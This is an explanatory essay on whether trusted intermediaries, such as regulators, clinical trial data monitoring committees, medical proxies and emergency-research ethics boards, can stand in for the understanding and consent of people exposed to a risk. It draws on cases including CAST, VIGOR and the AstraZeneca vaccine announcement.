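# Trusted intermediaries as proxies for the understanding of people exposed to a risk

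## What an intermediary is asked to do for people who cannot see the evidence

An intermediary is a person or organisation that sees evidence the people at risk cannot see, and then reports, certifies or decides on their behalf. For example, an outside body may read a company's confidential test results about a danger that the company's work poses to the public. Intermediaries include committees that monitor clinical trials, aviation regulators, environmental auditors, legislators who oversee secret programmes and, more recently, the evaluators whom AI companies allow to examine their models. The arrangement is mostly unremarkable, but it becomes a problem when somebody treats the intermediary's knowledge as the public's own and concludes that the people at risk have accepted the risk.

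Suppose a chemical company, the risk-imposer, wants to store a toxic gas in a large tank above a town. Its engineers have heated the tank's relief valves until some failed, and the company keeps the results confidential because a rival could copy the valve design and a saboteur could learn from the failures. A state inspectorate reads the file and issues a two-page statement that the tank is safe enough. The townspeople, who are the exposed people, can read only the statement. Whether they could agree to live under the tank on the basis of that statement depends on what consent is for and how much a person must know to give it.

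### What consent requires

Most of the theory comes from medicine. Eyal (2025), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent*, describes consent as a transaction in which one person agrees to let another do a particular thing to them, under a particular description. If the person is informed, acts voluntarily and is capable of deciding, their agreement makes permissible an act that would otherwise wrong them. Eyal groups the arguments for requiring consent by what they appeal to: protection from harm, autonomy (roughly, governing one's own life), prevention of abuses such as deceit, trust, ownership of one's own body, freedom from another's arbitrary control, and personal integrity.

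An inspectorate can serve some of these ends even if the town understands nothing about the risk. A competent inspector who rejects a bad valve protects people who have never heard of the valve, but the inspector cannot exercise their autonomy for them in the same way. Good supervision does not fully address even the concern about arbitrary control. Eyal observes that some institutions may already watch doctors and researchers closely enough to stop them from mistreating anyone with impunity, and that common sense still requires them to ask the patient.

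Philosophers usually hold that consent is valid only if the party seeking it has disclosed certain information (the disclosure condition) and the person giving it understands that information (the understanding condition). In practice, many people consent without this understanding. *Informed Consent* (Millum and Bromwich 2021) cites a survey of American cancer patients in clinical trials. In that survey, 29% wrongly agreed that the treatment being studied had already been proved the best for their type of cancer, and another 40% were unsure. About 64% failed to identify that the trial carried risks beyond those of standard care. If valid consent requires understanding such facts, much medical research proceeds without valid consent.

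Sreenivasan (2007) argues in *Does Informed Consent to Research Require Comprehension?* that making comprehension a condition of valid consent confuses an ethical aspiration with a minimum standard. He adds that this condition puts the whole burden of producing comprehension on investigators and would end many otherwise ethical studies. Experts seem drawn to his view even when it conflicts with their stated principles. Millum and Bromwich describe a panel that agreed on a list of facts people must understand before they take part in biobank research, which uses stored tissue samples. The panel then learned that a third of potential participants still missed some of those facts after review and retesting. On several items, more than 30% of the panel was unwilling to exclude the people who had missed them.

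Millum and Bromwich separate disclosure from understanding by imagining two trials of a drug that has risks A, B, C and D. In the first, the researcher knows only of A and B, discloses both, and warns that there may be unknown risks. In the second, she also knows of C but says nothing about it. The two participants understand exactly the same things, yet the consent seems valid in the first trial and invalid in the second, so the difference must lie in the researcher's conduct. By choosing what the participant gets to consider, she takes control of the decision. She must therefore disclose whatever she knows, has reason to think relevant, and judges that the participant would reasonably expect to hear. The participant needs to understand only that they are giving consent, how to give or refuse it, and what act they are consenting to.

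The tank company resembles the researcher who knows about C. It has told the inspectorate, but the residents are the ones who would breathe the gas. The company might reply that everyone knows valve tests are confidential, so no resident reasonably expects to see them. That is a fair reason to withhold the design drawings but a poor reason to withhold the failure rate, because it would let a company escape almost all of its duty to disclose by announcing that it keeps secrets.

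Dougherty (2020), in *Informed Consent, Disclosure, and Understanding*, keeps both the disclosure and understanding conditions but gives them different grounds. Disclosure is a duty of the party seeking consent. Suppose officials dig up hazardous waste, and a pedestrian is injured while taking a shortcut across the site. Whether the pedestrian's choice relieves the officials of responsibility depends partly on whether they publicised the danger. The duty requires only reasonable steps. A researcher who gave a patient a radium enema in 1900, when nobody knew that radioactivity was dangerous, breached no duty by failing to mention the danger, but a researcher who knew of it in 2000 and stayed silent could not appeal to the patient's consent.

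Reasonable steps to inform someone may still not be enough for valid consent. In another of Dougherty's cases, a medic finds a refugee under a partly destroyed shelter, and they share no language. Pulling the refugee out carries a 50% risk of paralysis. Engineers could do it safely, but waiting for them carries a 10% chance that the shelter will collapse first and kill the refugee. Propping up the structure would crush the refugee's foot. The medic mimes pulling, and the refugee gives a thumbs-up. The medic has disclosed everything that gestures can convey, but Dougherty argues that this is not valid consent because the refugee knows neither the risk of paralysis nor the alternatives. The medic may have to act anyway, but on a judgement of the refugee's best interests and without claiming permission. A thumbs-down might carry more weight, since Dougherty thinks a refusal can have moral force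 with less information than consent needs.

This version of the understanding condition is the most demanding for intermediaries. For consent to be valid, the person giving it must personally understand the main risks, the benefits and the alternatives. But Dougherty allows that people can accept a risk whose nature they don't understand, as long as they know that it exists and roughly how likely and how bad it is. For example, a patient who knows that an operation has a large chance of minor side effects can agree to it without learning what the side effects are.

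The townspeople, then, could have most of what they need to decide without seeing the valve drawings. The inspectorate could tell them that a release should be expected about once in 200 years, that it would probably kill people in the lower streets, and that the company could store the gas elsewhere at greater cost. They would be taking the figures on trust, but they would understand the risk themselves. If they were told only that the storage was "safe enough", they could not weigh the danger against the cost of moving the gas.

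Secrecy can also be wrong because it breaches a duty of transparency, even if the breach does not by itself invalidate anyone's consent. Dougherty treats transparency as a separate ground for disclosure because it helps outsiders hold professionals to account and limits the power professionals have over the people they treat or study.

The town might prefer not to decide. Some patients ask a doctor or a village elder to choose for them, and Eyal calls the question of which decisions people may hand over "complex and under-explored". Bioethicists usually disapprove of blanket consent to whatever the doctor thinks appropriate, but they object less to a waiver that the patient can withdraw at any time. By the same reasoning, a town that votes to abide by the inspectorate's rulings, and can later vote to stop, has consented to a procedure, though voting this way does not mean it has formed any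 view of the tank.

It is also not possible to give every resident of every town a veto. Eyal points out that people do not think a change in traffic rules needs each citizen's consent, even when it changes accident rates on a large scale. In such cases an intermediary needs a mandate, meaning authority to act for the exposed people that comes from them or from a law they can change. Medicine has standards for deciding on behalf of patients who cannot decide for themselves, and political theorists have accounts of representation. A body does not acquire authority under any of these views simply by reading a confidential file.

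### Reporting, certifying and authorising

An inspectorate that has the valve file can do three jobs. It reports when it passes on what it found, for instance that 11 of 200 valves failed below their rated temperature. It certifies when it vouches that the tank meets a standard, such as a rule that no more than one valve in ten may fail. It authorises when it permits the company to fill the tank. One office often does all three in a single letter, which makes them easy to confuse.

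Doing one of these jobs well does not accomplish the others. The report may be accurate and still leave open whether 11 failures are too many. The certificate may be correct, since 11 in 200 is well within the standard of one in ten, but that standard may date from a time when nobody lived below the site. Faithfully applying an outdated rule does not make the town safer. A resident who reads the certificate learns that the tank met the standard, but not how much danger remains when it does. Even an honest certifier therefore cannot meet the understanding condition with a certificate alone.

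Whoever authorises the tank has to decide whether forty jobs and cheaper storage are worth a small chance of deaths in the lower streets, and whether it matters that the jobs would go to people who live somewhere else. The file does not address these questions. Eyal reports that in medicine, one familiar argument for asking patients is that a doctor's training does little to teach what a patient cares about besides health. A valve engineer is no better placed to know what a town cares about. Conversely, an elected council may have the right to permit the tank but nobody on its staff who can read a test report.

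Independent review of medical research has the same limits. Eyal notes that such review makes some studies so safe that, with or without consent, they impose less risk than similar ordinary care. This protects participants, but the reviewers have not agreed to take part on anybody's behalf, and where a study needs the participant's consent, the researcher must still ask for it.

### Secret evidence and difficult evidence

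The town may be unable to judge the file because the company will not release it, or because nobody without training in chemical engineering could follow it. Burrell's *How the Machine Thinks* (2016) identifies similar obstacles to understanding the algorithms that filter spam and score credit, namely corporate or state secrecy and a lack of technical knowledge. The paper adds a third obstacle, the character and scale of machine-learning systems themselves.

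Evidence that is hard to understand is a milder obstacle than evidence the residents cannot see. If the file is public, the town can hire its own engineer, a university group can redo the calculations, and a retired employee can write to the newspaper. Where experts disagree, the residents can at least see that they do. They still have to take a second opinion on trust, but the inspectorate knows that other people may check its reading, and somebody has a chance of finding a mistake before the tank fails.

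That chance mostly disappears when the file is secret, because outsiders cannot compare the inspectorate's statement with the evidence behind it. Careful, lazy and dishonest readings of the file can all produce the same two-page statement. As partial remedies, a second body with access can repeat the work, and residents can look at the inspectorate's record on other tanks or at the penalties its officers face for lying. Most of these checks give evidence about whoever read the file and only indirectly about the valves. Redaction, the removal of confidential passages before publication, makes matters worse, because residents cannot tell whether a blacked-out paragraph held a trade secret or a failed test.

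The secrecy may still be justified, since residents do not want a saboteur to have the file either. *On Combating the Abuse of State Secrecy* (Sagar, 2007) takes up the political theorist Dennis Thompson's point that the conflict over state secrets lies within democracy itself, where accountability requires publicity. The people who most need to check the intermediary may have good reason to want the evidence kept secret, even from themselves.

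### Capture, and four questions for any intermediary

An intermediary can also come to serve the party that imposes the risk instead of the people exposed to it. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, say regulation is captured when the regulated industry deliberately turns it, consistently or repeatedly, from the public interest toward the industry's own. The result matters more to exposed people than the intent, so this section uses a wider definition, under which an intermediary is captured if it comes to serve the risk-imposer through money, working relationships or dependence on the risk-imposer's information. Kwak (2014), in *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis*, describes all three routes. An agency may rely on the firms it regulates for funds, or its staff may hope for better-paid jobs with them. Regulators may absorb the outlook of the people they spend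 time with. An agency acting in good faith may depend on industry information that it cannot review sceptically.

Carpenter and Moss think that observers diagnose capture far too readily. They distinguish strong capture, where the public would be better off with no regulation or a wholly new regime, from weak capture, where regulation still does more good than harm. To establish either, an investigator has to show that decisions moved away from the public interest. Outsiders can seldom show that when the evidence behind the decisions is secret, and an honest intermediary will find it just as hard to show that it has not been captured.

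How far an intermediary can stand in for exposed people depends on who chose it, what it can check, what it can disclose, and what it can stop. An inspector whom the company picked and pays has no mandate from the town and has a reason to keep the company happy. An inspector who reruns the valve tests can check the company's results, while one who reads only the company's summary has to rely on it. Residents can form their own judgement if the inspectorate may publish the failure rate and the likely deaths, but not if it may publish only a verdict. If the inspectorate finds a dangerous valve but has no power to keep the tank empty, the town's safety depends on what the company does with the finding.

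## Monitoring committees in clinical trials

Patients in a clinical trial sign a form accepting its risks, but they do not see the evidence about the size of those risks while the trial is running. In a typical large trial, researchers randomly assign patients to a new treatment or to a comparison such as a placebo, and often neither the patients nor their doctors know who is receiving which. As patients recover, fall ill or die, one group may start to do better than the other. A data monitoring committee, also called a data and safety monitoring board, compares the groups during the trial and advises the sponsor, usually a drug company or a public agency, to continue, change or stop the trial.

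The US Food and Drug Administration, which regulates medicines, set out its current guidance in *Establishment and Operation of Clinical Trial Data Monitoring Committees* (2006). The guidance traces the idea of a formal committee to 1967, when advisers to the US National Institutes of Health reasoned that somebody had to watch the results as they came in, but that the people running a trial might not be objective about them. A committee can have as few as three members. Most are doctors in the relevant specialty, and at least one is a statistician.

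The committee usually receives a report in two parts. The open part, which the sponsor can read, covers matters such as recruitment and dropouts for the trial as a whole. The closed part compares deaths, illnesses and side effects between the groups, and normally only the committee and the statistician who prepared it can read it. Some people have proposed labelling the groups "A" and "B" even for the committee, to keep it neutral. The FDA recommends against this, because a committee that doesn't know which group received the drug can't weigh the drug's benefits against its harms.

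### Why the results stay secret

In *Maintaining confidentiality of interim data to enhance trial integrity and credibility*, Fleming, Sharples and colleagues (2008) argue that early results are unreliable and that people act on them anyway. In a Toronto trial of radiation before surgery for rectal cancer, the participating doctors regularly saw interim results, which suggested no benefit. The trial ended after enrolling only 125 patients, and it took another trial to settle the question. In a trial of the kidney cancer drug sorafenib, placebo patients could switch to the drug after early figures showed that it slowed the disease. Nobody could then tell from the trial whether sorafenib lengthened life, though the patients who switched may have thought getting the drug was worth that loss.

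The VALUE trial, which compared two blood-pressure drugs in about 15,000 patients, shows how misleading early results can be. By August 2000, 178 patients on valsartan had died, compared with 141 on amlodipine. A rough test divides the difference between the two counts by the square root of their sum. The result, z, is the size of the difference relative to the variation that chance typically produces. Researchers conventionally call a result significant if z is above 1.96 or below −1.96, because chance alone would produce such a large difference only 5% of the time. Here z was 37 divided by √319, or 2.07, so valsartan looked deadlier by the usual standard. By the end of the trial, 841 patients on valsartan and 818 on amlodipine had died, and z was below 0.6.

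Experts almost all favour keeping interim results secret, but there is less evidence for secrecy than their agreement suggests. *Sharing interim trial results by the Data Safety Monitoring Board* (Borg Debono, Mbuagbaw and Thabane, 2017) reviewed 162 publications on sharing these results with people outside the board. Of these, 129 gave their authors' views, 27 were research guidelines and only 6 drew on surveys. Fleming and colleagues also describe a case which suggests that patients can hear encouraging news about a drug without abandoning a trial of it. In 1998 a European trial reported that betaseron slowed secondary-progressive multiple sclerosis: 39% of patients on the drug got worse, against 50% on placebo. A North American trial of the same drug was halfway through. Its board told the investigators that the trial was still worth finishing, but released no figures. Enough patients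 stayed for the trial to finish on time, and it found no benefit, with 36% getting worse on the drug and 34% on placebo.

A board can also reveal which way its evidence points without releasing the numbers. In 1994 a trial reported that oral ganciclovir prevented disease from a common virus, cytomegalovirus, in people with HIV. The board of a similar trial had seen little sign of this benefit in its own data, and 9% of the trial's patients on the drug had died, compared with 7% on placebo. On the board's recommendation, the patients and their doctors received letters explaining that the results so far "did not support the conclusions" of the first trial. The letters gave participants information relevant to their own decision without ending the second trial, which continued for another year and found no meaningful benefit.

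### How much evidence is enough to stop

Suppose a treatment does nothing and a committee checks the results five times at equal intervals, stopping the trial whenever z passes 1.96. A single check has a 5% chance of a false positive. Five checks on entirely separate data would have a 23% chance of at least one, since 1 − 0.95⁵ is about 0.23. Each check in a trial includes the data from the earlier ones, so the results tend to agree and the chance is lower, about 14%, but still nearly three times the error rate the researchers intended.

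In 1979 Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming, who later defended confidentiality, published a remedy that many trials now use. It sets a very high threshold for the first look and lowers it as the data accumulate. For look k of K, the threshold is C × √(K/k), where C is a constant chosen to keep the overall false-positive rate at 5%. With five looks, C is about 2.04. The table applies the thresholds to an imaginary trial that has two equal groups and is due to end after 400 deaths.

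| Look | Deaths so far | O'Brien-Fleming threshold for z | Chance of so large a gap at that look alone | Smallest split that crosses it | Smallest split that crosses 1.96 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 | 4.56 | 0.0005% | 61 to 19 | 49 to 31 |
| 2 | 160 | 3.23 | 0.1% | 101 to 59 | 93 to 67 |
| 3 | 240 | 2.63 | 0.9% | 141 to 99 | 136 to 104 |
| 4 | 320 | 2.28 | 2.3% | 181 to 139 | 178 to 142 |
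| 5 | 400 | 2.04 | 4.1% | 221 to 179 | 220 to 180 |

The O'Brien-Fleming rule requires the same excess, 42 deaths, at every look. An excess that size is extraordinary among 80 deaths but only moderately surprising among 400. The rule therefore makes it very hard to stop a trial early but barely raises the threshold at the end, when the required split is 221 to 179 instead of 220 to 180.

These thresholds guide the committee but do not bind it. For example, FDA says a committee may want more data if a drug crosses the threshold for benefit just as worrying side effects appear. However, if a committee stops a trial for benefit before the threshold is crossed, the 5% guarantee no longer holds. Committees usually demand less proof of harm than of benefit, since a sponsor is not entitled to keep exposing patients until the harm is beyond doubt. They may also stop a trial for futility, when it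 is very unlikely to show the benefit it was designed to detect.

### Two heart-rhythm drugs, a painkiller and a vaccine

The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) is a clear example of a monitoring board protecting trial participants. People who have frequent extra heartbeats after a heart attack are more likely to die suddenly, and the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute sponsored CAST to find out whether drugs that suppress the extra beats also prevent deaths. Enrolment began in June 1987, and the board was due to meet twice a year. According to a chapter in *Data Monitoring in Clinical Trials*, the trial used a one-tailed test, which looks for an effect in only one direction. Proving harm was not the main aim, and the designers thought a board would be unlikely to let a trial continue until harm was proved to the usual standard.

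The board reviewed the data on 11 April 1989 and was surprised, according to the editorial *Consequences of the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial*. Patients taking encainide or flecainide had suffered 56 deaths or non-fatal cardiac arrests, against 22 among those on the matching placebos. The trial's steering chairman gave the press these figures two weeks later, as reported in Pink Sheet's *Bristol-Myers' Enkaid, Riker's Tambocor Will Be Indicated Only for Life-Threatening Arrhythmias*. By the rough test above, z was about 3.9. The board recommended stopping both drugs. NEJM Journal Watch's *Final Report CAST Study* (1991) gives the final count as 63 deaths among 755 patients on the drugs (8.3%) and 26 among 743 on placebo (3.5%). The trial continued with a third drug, moricizine, until excess deaths ended that part too, according to NHLBI's *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST)*.

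The board of the VIGOR trial faced a less obvious choice. VIGOR compared Merck's painkiller Vioxx with an older one, naproxen, in 8,076 people with rheumatoid arthritis, to see whether Vioxx caused fewer serious stomach and bowel problems. In November 1999 the board learned that 79 of roughly 4,000 patients on Vioxx had died or had serious heart problems, against 41 on naproxen, according to documents that the American broadcaster NPR later reported. The rough test gives a z of about 3.5 for this difference. When the board met again in December, the risk was still about twice as high on Vioxx. The board let the trial continue but asked Merck to plan a separate analysis of the heart problems.

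The trial found that Vioxx roughly halved serious stomach and bowel problems. It also recorded 20 heart attacks among patients taking Vioxx and 4 among those taking naproxen, though the article published in 2000 left out three of the 20. Merck withdrew the drug in 2004, after another trial found more heart attacks and strokes with Vioxx than with a placebo. Critics faulted the VIGOR board for letting the trial continue and criticized its chair for his ties to Merck. NPR reported that he and his wife owned about $73,000 of the company's stock.

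The board did have reasons to continue. Without a placebo group, it could not tell whether Vioxx caused heart attacks or naproxen prevented them. Merck preferred the second explanation. FDA also accepts that a committee may need firmer evidence of harm when a treatment is showing a benefit, because it has to weigh the two. But it hardly mattered to a patient choosing between these two painkillers which explanation was right, because fewer people were having heart attacks on naproxen. FDA's guidance, issued six years after VIGOR, lists options short of stopping a trial, including telling participants about a newly identified risk and asking them to consent again.

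In March 2021 a monitoring board objected to results that its trial's sponsor had announced to the public. On 22 March AstraZeneca said that its Covid-19 vaccine had been 79% effective against symptomatic illness in a trial of more than 32,000 people, mostly in the United States. The figure was based on 141 cases up to mid-February. The board, which the National Institutes of Health had set up, had already seen later data. That night it wrote to the company and to government agencies, saying that the company had used outdated results and that newer data gave a figure between 69% and 74%. One of the agencies made the board's concern public within hours. Three days later, AstraZeneca reported 76%, based on 190 cases.

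The board caught a selective announcement that almost nobody else could have checked. It could do this because it had seen the data and the company had not appointed it. The company's new figure, 76%, was still above the range in the board's letter, and the drop from 79% would have changed few people's minds about the vaccine. The public heard about the board's objection only because an agency decided to publish it.

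### Who chooses the members

The sponsor or the trial's steering committee generally chooses the members of a monitoring committee, according to FDA guidance, and the sponsor often picks the chair. FDA advises sponsors to keep out people with serious conflicts of interest, such as a substantial financial interest in the result, strong views about the treatments, or close relationships with the trial's investigators. Investigators in the trial should not sit on its committee, since knowing the early results could change whom they enrol. People with smaller conflicts may serve if the other members know about those conflicts.

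A charter sets out the committee's procedures, including who can see the data, who can attend meetings and how the committee handles conflicts. Either the sponsor or the committee may draft it, with the other's agreement. Very little of this is compulsory. US regulations require a committee only for certain emergency studies that enrol patients without their consent, and "should" in FDA guidance means a recommendation.

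In February 2024, the FDA proposed replacing its 2006 guidance with *Use of Data Monitoring Committees in Clinical Trials* (2024), but the draft had still not taken effect in July 2026. The draft says members should have no financial ties to the sponsor, according to *Data Monitoring Committees in Clinical Trials* (2024), a summary by the law firm Hall Render. This is stricter than the 2006 guidance. But the 2006 guidance also suggests that some committees could include a person who has the disease, or a close relative of one, to bring in the perspective of the people under study. *How to Run DMC?* (Tobolowsky, Li and Clissold, 2024) points out that the draft drops this advice.

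International standards give sponsors even more discretion. The European Medicines Agency's edition of the *ICH E6(R3) Guideline for Good Clinical Practice* (2026), a set of rules shared by regulators in many countries, states that a sponsor "may consider" setting up an independent committee. Committees whose work could affect participants' safety should have relevant expertise and written procedures, such as a charter. They should document their decisions, and their conflicts of interest should be managed.

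None of these documents gives the committee power to stop a trial. It makes a recommendation, and the sponsor decides. The people in charge can also stop a trial that the committee thinks should continue. The ADAPT trial was testing whether the painkillers celecoxib and naproxen could prevent Alzheimer's disease when a 2004 study linked celecoxib to heart problems. ADAPT's steering committee then looked at the interim data itself, halted the trial against the monitoring committee's view, and announced concerns about both drugs. Fleming and colleagues report that the excess of heart problems on naproxen was entirely consistent with chance, yet the announcement turned many people against the drug.

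### Agreeing to a procedure without seeing the data

The usual defence of this secrecy is that participants have consented to a procedure. Before joining, they can learn that a committee will see the results, that they themselves will not, and that the trial will continue unless the evidence becomes strong. If they accept those terms, running the trial accordingly does not wrong them. Miller and Wendler (2008) defend monitoring for benefit along these lines in *Is it ethical to keep interim findings of randomised controlled trials confidential?* They argue that such monitoring need not deceive anyone if researchers disclose it in advance, that it leaves participants no worse off than in ordinary care, and that it is an acceptable limit on the options a trial offers.

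Richard Lilford and colleagues object, in a passage that Fleming and colleagues quote, that a system that "perpetuates ignorance" treats participants as a mere means to an end. Fleming and colleagues reply that withholding unreliable data does not perpetuate ignorance. This reply overlooks that such data could still matter to a participant. Suppose that the committee in the 400-death trial sees 138 deaths in one group and 102 in the other at its third look. That difference is not enough to stop the trial, but a patient in the first group might reasonably want to change treatment without waiting for proof. Fleming and colleagues' better reply is that many people join trials partly to help future patients, and a trial that collapses early defeats that purpose.

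The consent form also gives participants more rights than most people exposed to a risk have. Under EMA's guideline, participants or their legal representatives must have time to ask questions before signing, and participants may leave at any time without penalty, for example because they distrust the committee. But the right to leave is less useful without the results, because participants can't tell when leaving would be wise.

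The guideline also entitles participants to hear promptly about new information that may affect their willingness to continue. A split of 138 to 102 is such information, but the committee keeps it from the sponsor and the doctors, so the people responsible for informing participants cannot pass it on. Consent to the procedure has to cover this withholding, so the form should state that the committee may see signs that one treatment is worse and not disclose them for some time.

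Participants may not know the stopping rules either. EUPATI's *Within trial decisions*, written to educate patients, states that the consent form must include clearly defined rules. Under the international guideline, the form need only give the foreseeable circumstances in which a person's participation may end. Dougherty requires that people understand roughly how likely and how bad a risk is, and a form that included the stopping rule could bring participants close to that. In the imaginary trial, participants could learn in advance that one group might have up to 40 more deaths than the other, out of 240, before the rule called for a stop. They would then understand roughly how much the secrecy could hide from them, although this limit would not be guaranteed, because the committee would be free to depart from the rule.

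The argument fails for people who never enrolled. Vioxx had been on sale for about six months when the VIGOR board first discussed the heart problems, and the people buying it had not agreed that a committee could keep such findings to itself. Nor was the board set up to serve them, as FDA describes a committee's safety role as covering people in the trial and those who may still join it. The argument also fails for patients who were taking encainide or flecainide outside CAST, and for the public when AI evaluators such as METR read a company's confidential results.

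Outsiders arguably benefit from the secrecy, because they need trials that give reliable answers. Valsartan's users would have gained nothing from a false alarm in 2000. But this argument would apply equally if they had refused the secrecy, because it concerns only what is good for them. A public regulator with access to the interim data might act for them under a legal mandate. In the United States, however, FDA staff generally do not see the interim results, so that the results can't influence their decisions about changes to the trial.

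## Proxy consent in medicine and emergency trials without consent

Unlike someone joining an ordinary clinical trial, a man found unconscious and bleeding cannot read a consent form, but doctors still have to treat him. If there is time, they look for another person, most often a relative, who can give permission for him. This is called proxy consent. In a few American emergency trials, researchers may even give an experimental treatment without anyone's consent if they meet a list of other conditions. Proxy consent and these trials are the closest precedents for the idea that an intermediary's knowledge can replace that of the people exposed to a risk.

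### When one person may decide for another

A proxy takes over only when a patient lacks capacity, meaning the ability to understand and make the decision at hand. Appel (2024) explains in *Capacity, Informed Consent, and Third-Party Decision-Making* that doctors assess capacity separately for each decision. A confused patient may be unable to weigh up an operation but still able to name the daughter who should decide about it. If the patient has named nobody, most American states choose a proxy from a ranked list. New York's list begins with any guardian already authorized to make health care decisions, followed by the spouse or domestic partner, adult children, parents, siblings and close friends.

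The proxy should look first to any instructions the patient left, for example in a living will, which records the treatments a person would accept or refuse. If these do not settle the question, the proxy uses substituted judgement and tries to decide as the patient would have. If nobody can tell what the patient would have wanted, the proxy follows the best-interests standard and chooses what would be best for the patient. This standard also applies to people who never had capacity, such as someone with a severe cognitive impairment since childhood.

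Substituted judgement is meant to preserve the patient's autonomy, but many patients never considered their current situation, and how they lived in good health may be a poor guide to what they would choose when ill. Appel also describes "bargaining down", in which people who become seriously impaired accept a life they once said they could not tolerate. A proxy may therefore predict the patient's earlier opinion perfectly and still be wrong about what the patient wants now.

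Courts sometimes require strong evidence of what the patient wanted. Nancy Cruzan was 25 when a car accident in Missouri in 1983 left her in a persistent vegetative state. Her parents asked to stop her tube feeding, partly because she had once said she would not want to live unless she could be "at least halfway normal". In 1990 the US Supreme Court ruled, five to four, that Missouri could require clear and convincing evidence of her own wishes. The state could require this even if nobody doubted that her parents loved her and understood her condition.

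A proxy's permission also allows less than permission from the person concerned. SACHRP, a committee that advises the US health department, concluded in its *Recommendations Regarding Research Involving Individuals with Impaired Decision-making* (2009) that a representative's consent to research "is not fully equivalent" to the participant's own, and that ethics boards should ordinarily set a lower limit on risk when they rely on it. If a study offers participants little or no direct benefit, the risk should generally be no more than slightly above minimal. Competent adults may accept more risk than that for the sake of science, but a proxy should not usually accept it on someone else's behalf.

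### How well proxies predict patients' wishes

Researchers cannot ask unconscious patients whether their proxies chose correctly, so they use imaginary cases. They might ask a patient whether doctors should restart her heart if it stopped after she had spent months in a coma, and separately ask her husband to predict her answer. *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (2006), a review by David Shalowitz and colleagues, combined 16 such studies, with 2,595 pairs of patients and proxies and 151 scenarios. The proxies were right 68% of the time. Proxies chosen by the patients did no better than next of kin assigned by law, and proxies who had discussed the patient's preferences with the patient did no better than those who had not.

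An accuracy of 68% is modest, since a coin toss would get half of all yes-or-no questions right. Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler (2007), in *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?*, compared proxies with a simple rule drawn from surveys of the American public. The rule predicts that patients want life-saving treatment if it offers at least a 1% chance of being able to reason, remember and communicate, and do not want it otherwise. It was right in 78.5% of cases, although it used no information about the individual patient. Proxies, who had often known the patient for decades, were right in 78.4% of cases in the same scenarios, which were probably easier than average. Several studies found that doctors did worse than relatives, so medical expertise did not make up for knowing the patient less well.

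Proxies may be even less reliable when the decision is about joining research. In *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers: informed consent in hypothetical acute stroke scenarios* (2013), 200 patients imagined having a stroke and choosing between the usual clot-dissolving drug and a place in a randomised trial. Forty-three chose the trial, but their proxies predicted this for only 9 of them. Patients and proxies still agreed in 74% of cases, because most patients would have refused the trial and most proxies expected them to. Overall agreement can therefore be high even when proxies are usually wrong about patients who hold the less common view.

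Later reviews have not overturned the 2006 result, but they complicate it. Spalding (2021), in *Accuracy in Surrogate End-of-Life Medical Decision-Making*, examined 25 studies and found generally poor agreement, though the quality of the methods varied. *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* (2024) reports a median agreement of 71%, and one of the studies it covers linked earlier discussions to substantially better predictions. Talking beforehand may therefore help some families, although it made no difference across the studies in the 2006 review.

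Some proxies also deliberately depart from the patient's wishes. NBER's *Decision-Making by Medical Surrogates for End-of-Life Patients* (2024) summarises a survey in which 23% of respondents said a proxy should choose life-extending care for a physically impaired patient who preferred comfort care. The respondents already knew the patient's preference, so more information about the patient would not correct this.

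A proxy must understand both the study and the patient. Barry, Craske and colleagues (2026), in *Proxy decision-making about participation in palliative care research*, reviewed 42 studies from many areas of medicine. In one study, only 36% of proxies could recall the trial's purpose. In another, proxies agreed more readily if researchers approached them just after a doctor had updated them on the patient. Barry and colleagues could not determine from the literature who should act as a proxy, but they suggest that how and why someone takes on the role may matter more than who it is.

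A survey might predict patients' choices more accurately than a proxy would, but Shalowitz and colleagues accept that patients may also care about who decides. A woman may want her husband to choose for her even though he will sometimes be wrong, because she trusts him and he will have to live with the result. An inspector who has read a confidential file about a gas tank has no such relationship with the people living below it.

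### The American rule for emergency research

Even a willing relative may arrive too late to consent, because a treatment that might save someone whose heart has stopped has to start within minutes. Researchers can seldom tell in advance whose heart will stop. *Critical Care Research and Informed Consent* (Saver, 1996) cites a manufacturer that wanted to test a resuscitation vest. Getting consent beforehand from people at risk would have meant approaching about 260,000 patients to enrol 400. At one medical centre, some doctors gave patients in cardiac arrest a high dose of epinephrine and others gave a standard dose. The patients had no choice of dose, and because the consent requirement prevented the centre from running a trial to compare the two, nobody learned which was better.

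Such obstacles nearly shut down American resuscitation research for almost four years, according to *Research Without Consent* (2003). In November 1996 a new rule, section 50.24 of the federal food and drug regulations, allowed some of this research to resume. Under the current text (eCFR, *Exception from informed consent requirements for emergency research*), an ethics board decides whether a trial qualifies, and a doctor who is not taking part in the trial must agree.

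The patients' lives must be in danger, the available treatments must be unproven or unsatisfactory, and research must be necessary to find out whether the new treatment is safe and effective. The patients must be unable to consent because of their medical condition, it must not be feasible to get consent from their legal representatives before treatment has to start, and researchers must have no reasonable way to identify likely participants beforehand. Animal studies and other evidence must support the possibility that the treatment will benefit the participants themselves. The risks must be reasonable given the patients' condition and the usual treatment, and the trial must be impracticable without the waiver.

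Researchers must still try to get consent when they can. They must define the period in which the treatment could work, and use that time to look for the patient's legal representative. If they cannot find one, they must try to reach another family member and ask whether that person objects. This relative can keep the patient out of the trial, even without the legal power to consent. FDA's *Protection of Human Subjects; Informed Consent* (1996), which gives the agency's reasons for the rule, adds that an objection counts even if there was time to explain only a few basic facts. Dougherty's view that a refusal can carry moral force with less information than consent requires would support this.

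The rule also imposes duties toward the public. Researchers or the ethics board must consult representatives of the communities where the trial will take place and from which its patients will come. The researchers must publicise the plan, its risks and its expected benefits before they begin, and publish the results afterwards. An independent committee must monitor the data. As soon as feasible, each patient, or a representative or relative, must be told that the patient has been enrolled in a trial and may leave it. FDA does not treat this notice as late consent, because it cannot prevent treatment already given.

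The rule requires consultation but does not say how many residents researchers must reach or how many must approve, and the ethics board makes the decision. The Indian Health Service, the federal agency that provides care to Native Americans, warned FDA about communities that distrust research. It argued that waiving consent might be fair where researchers cannot reach relatives because they have no telephone, but not where relatives would say no. FDA agreed that it would be unethical to allow a waiver "where if consent were requested, it would be refused". But nobody can check whether an individual patient would have refused. If four in five people in a city would agree to a trial and it enrols 100 residents at random, about 20 of them would have refused.

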